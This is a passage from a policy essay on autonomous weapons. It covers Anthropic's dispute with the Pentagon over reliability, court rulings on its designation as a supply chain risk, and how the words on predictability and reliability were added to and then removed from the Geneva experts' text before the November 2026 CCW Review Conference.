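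Reliability was therefore central to Anthropic's case on weapons, although it played no part in its objection to surveillance. Anthropic's position is closer to Arkin's than to the campaigners', because it would allow fully autonomous weapons once they were good enough. In public, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed mostly about who decides when the weapons are good enough. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not suppliers, normally set military policy. Anthropic can answer that a manufacturer often knows its product's faults best, and that it would be irresponsible for a manufacturer to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.

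The courts have not settled whether Claude could run a weapon. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that an appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case.

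Amodei's claim concerned large general-purpose models, so it is little evidence either way about the small recognition programs on attack drones. The US military's reported use of Claude also differed from what those programs do. RBC-Ukraine, again citing The Washington Post, says Claude helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If ten officers had worked around the clock to check those targets, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. A weapon doesn't meet the definition of autonomous if a person approves its targets, but a person working at that pace may not catch many errors.

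### How "reliable" came and went from the Geneva text

The governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft would have prohibited using any weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for testing, including realistic simulations, but had no clause on reliability. The disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants complained in January that previously agreed wording on predictability and reliability was missing. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for the section on testing and reviews to be included in a binding treaty.

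The Red Cross paper shows that by July a new draft had restored the wording that required weapons to identify, select and engage targets in an "adequately predictable and reliable" way. The draft also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. "Adequately" set no specific threshold, but a government would at least have had to explain why it thought its weapon was adequate.

On the last day of talks in early September, US and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours pressing for changes that removed the words "predictably" and "reliably", a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified, RBC-Ukraine reports. The Washington Post's account relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. In a public statement that supports part of that account, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought changes,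 some of them fundamental, at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The experts adopted the remaining text by consensus on 4 September. Their Dutch chair called it "a monumental result" and said it still required control and human judgement, and an understanding of a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. A state that knew from testing that its weapon often attacks the wrong things would meet the last requirement. The ordinary law of war might still prohibit using the weapon, but the text no longer separately requires that a weapon work as intended. The United States wanted this requirement removed, which is odd because its own directive requires weapons to work as anticipated in realistic conditions. It may have wanted to keep its options open while revising the directive, or simply objected to an international rule on the subject.

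The experts made progress on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. The chair also addressed the borderline case of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters. Soldiers selected the formation, but once the drones hunt for any tanks in the area, the software is selecting the targets. Lundgren and Wood still find the definition too broad, because debris from a system built only to destroy equipment can kill people.

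### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members meet every few years to review the treaty, and the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross urged states to use the conference to start negotiating binding rules and warned that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

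JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. They argued that existing law was written without automated targeting in mind. Partway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced the campaign's count, which JURIST describes as covering states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The 98 may not all be CCW members, since the campaign's earlier counts included states outside the treaty, but they were clearly a large majority of the governments that had taken a position.

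The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said existing law already covered these weapons and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. China supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus, and Britain wanted a new mandate that kept the broad agreement reached in September, but neither country's September statement called for a treaty.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened from its original form, a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night it had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the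 prohibitions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and criticises both governments, but the final wording matches the account.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) cites campaigners who saw it as the lowest common denominator. The ministry is right that governments now have a mandate to draft an instrument, which the experts' earlier task of listing "elements" did not quite give them. But the United States and Russia can still veto each clause, including any attempt to restore the requirement for reliability, and then veto making the instrument binding.

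Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as governments did with cluster munitions. When the CCW failed to agree on a ban, supporters negotiated their own treaty in 2008, without the United States or Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could prohibit attacks on people and set standards for testing, and it might discourage some manufacturers from supplying such weapons. It would not bind Russia, and Ukraine would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had refused.
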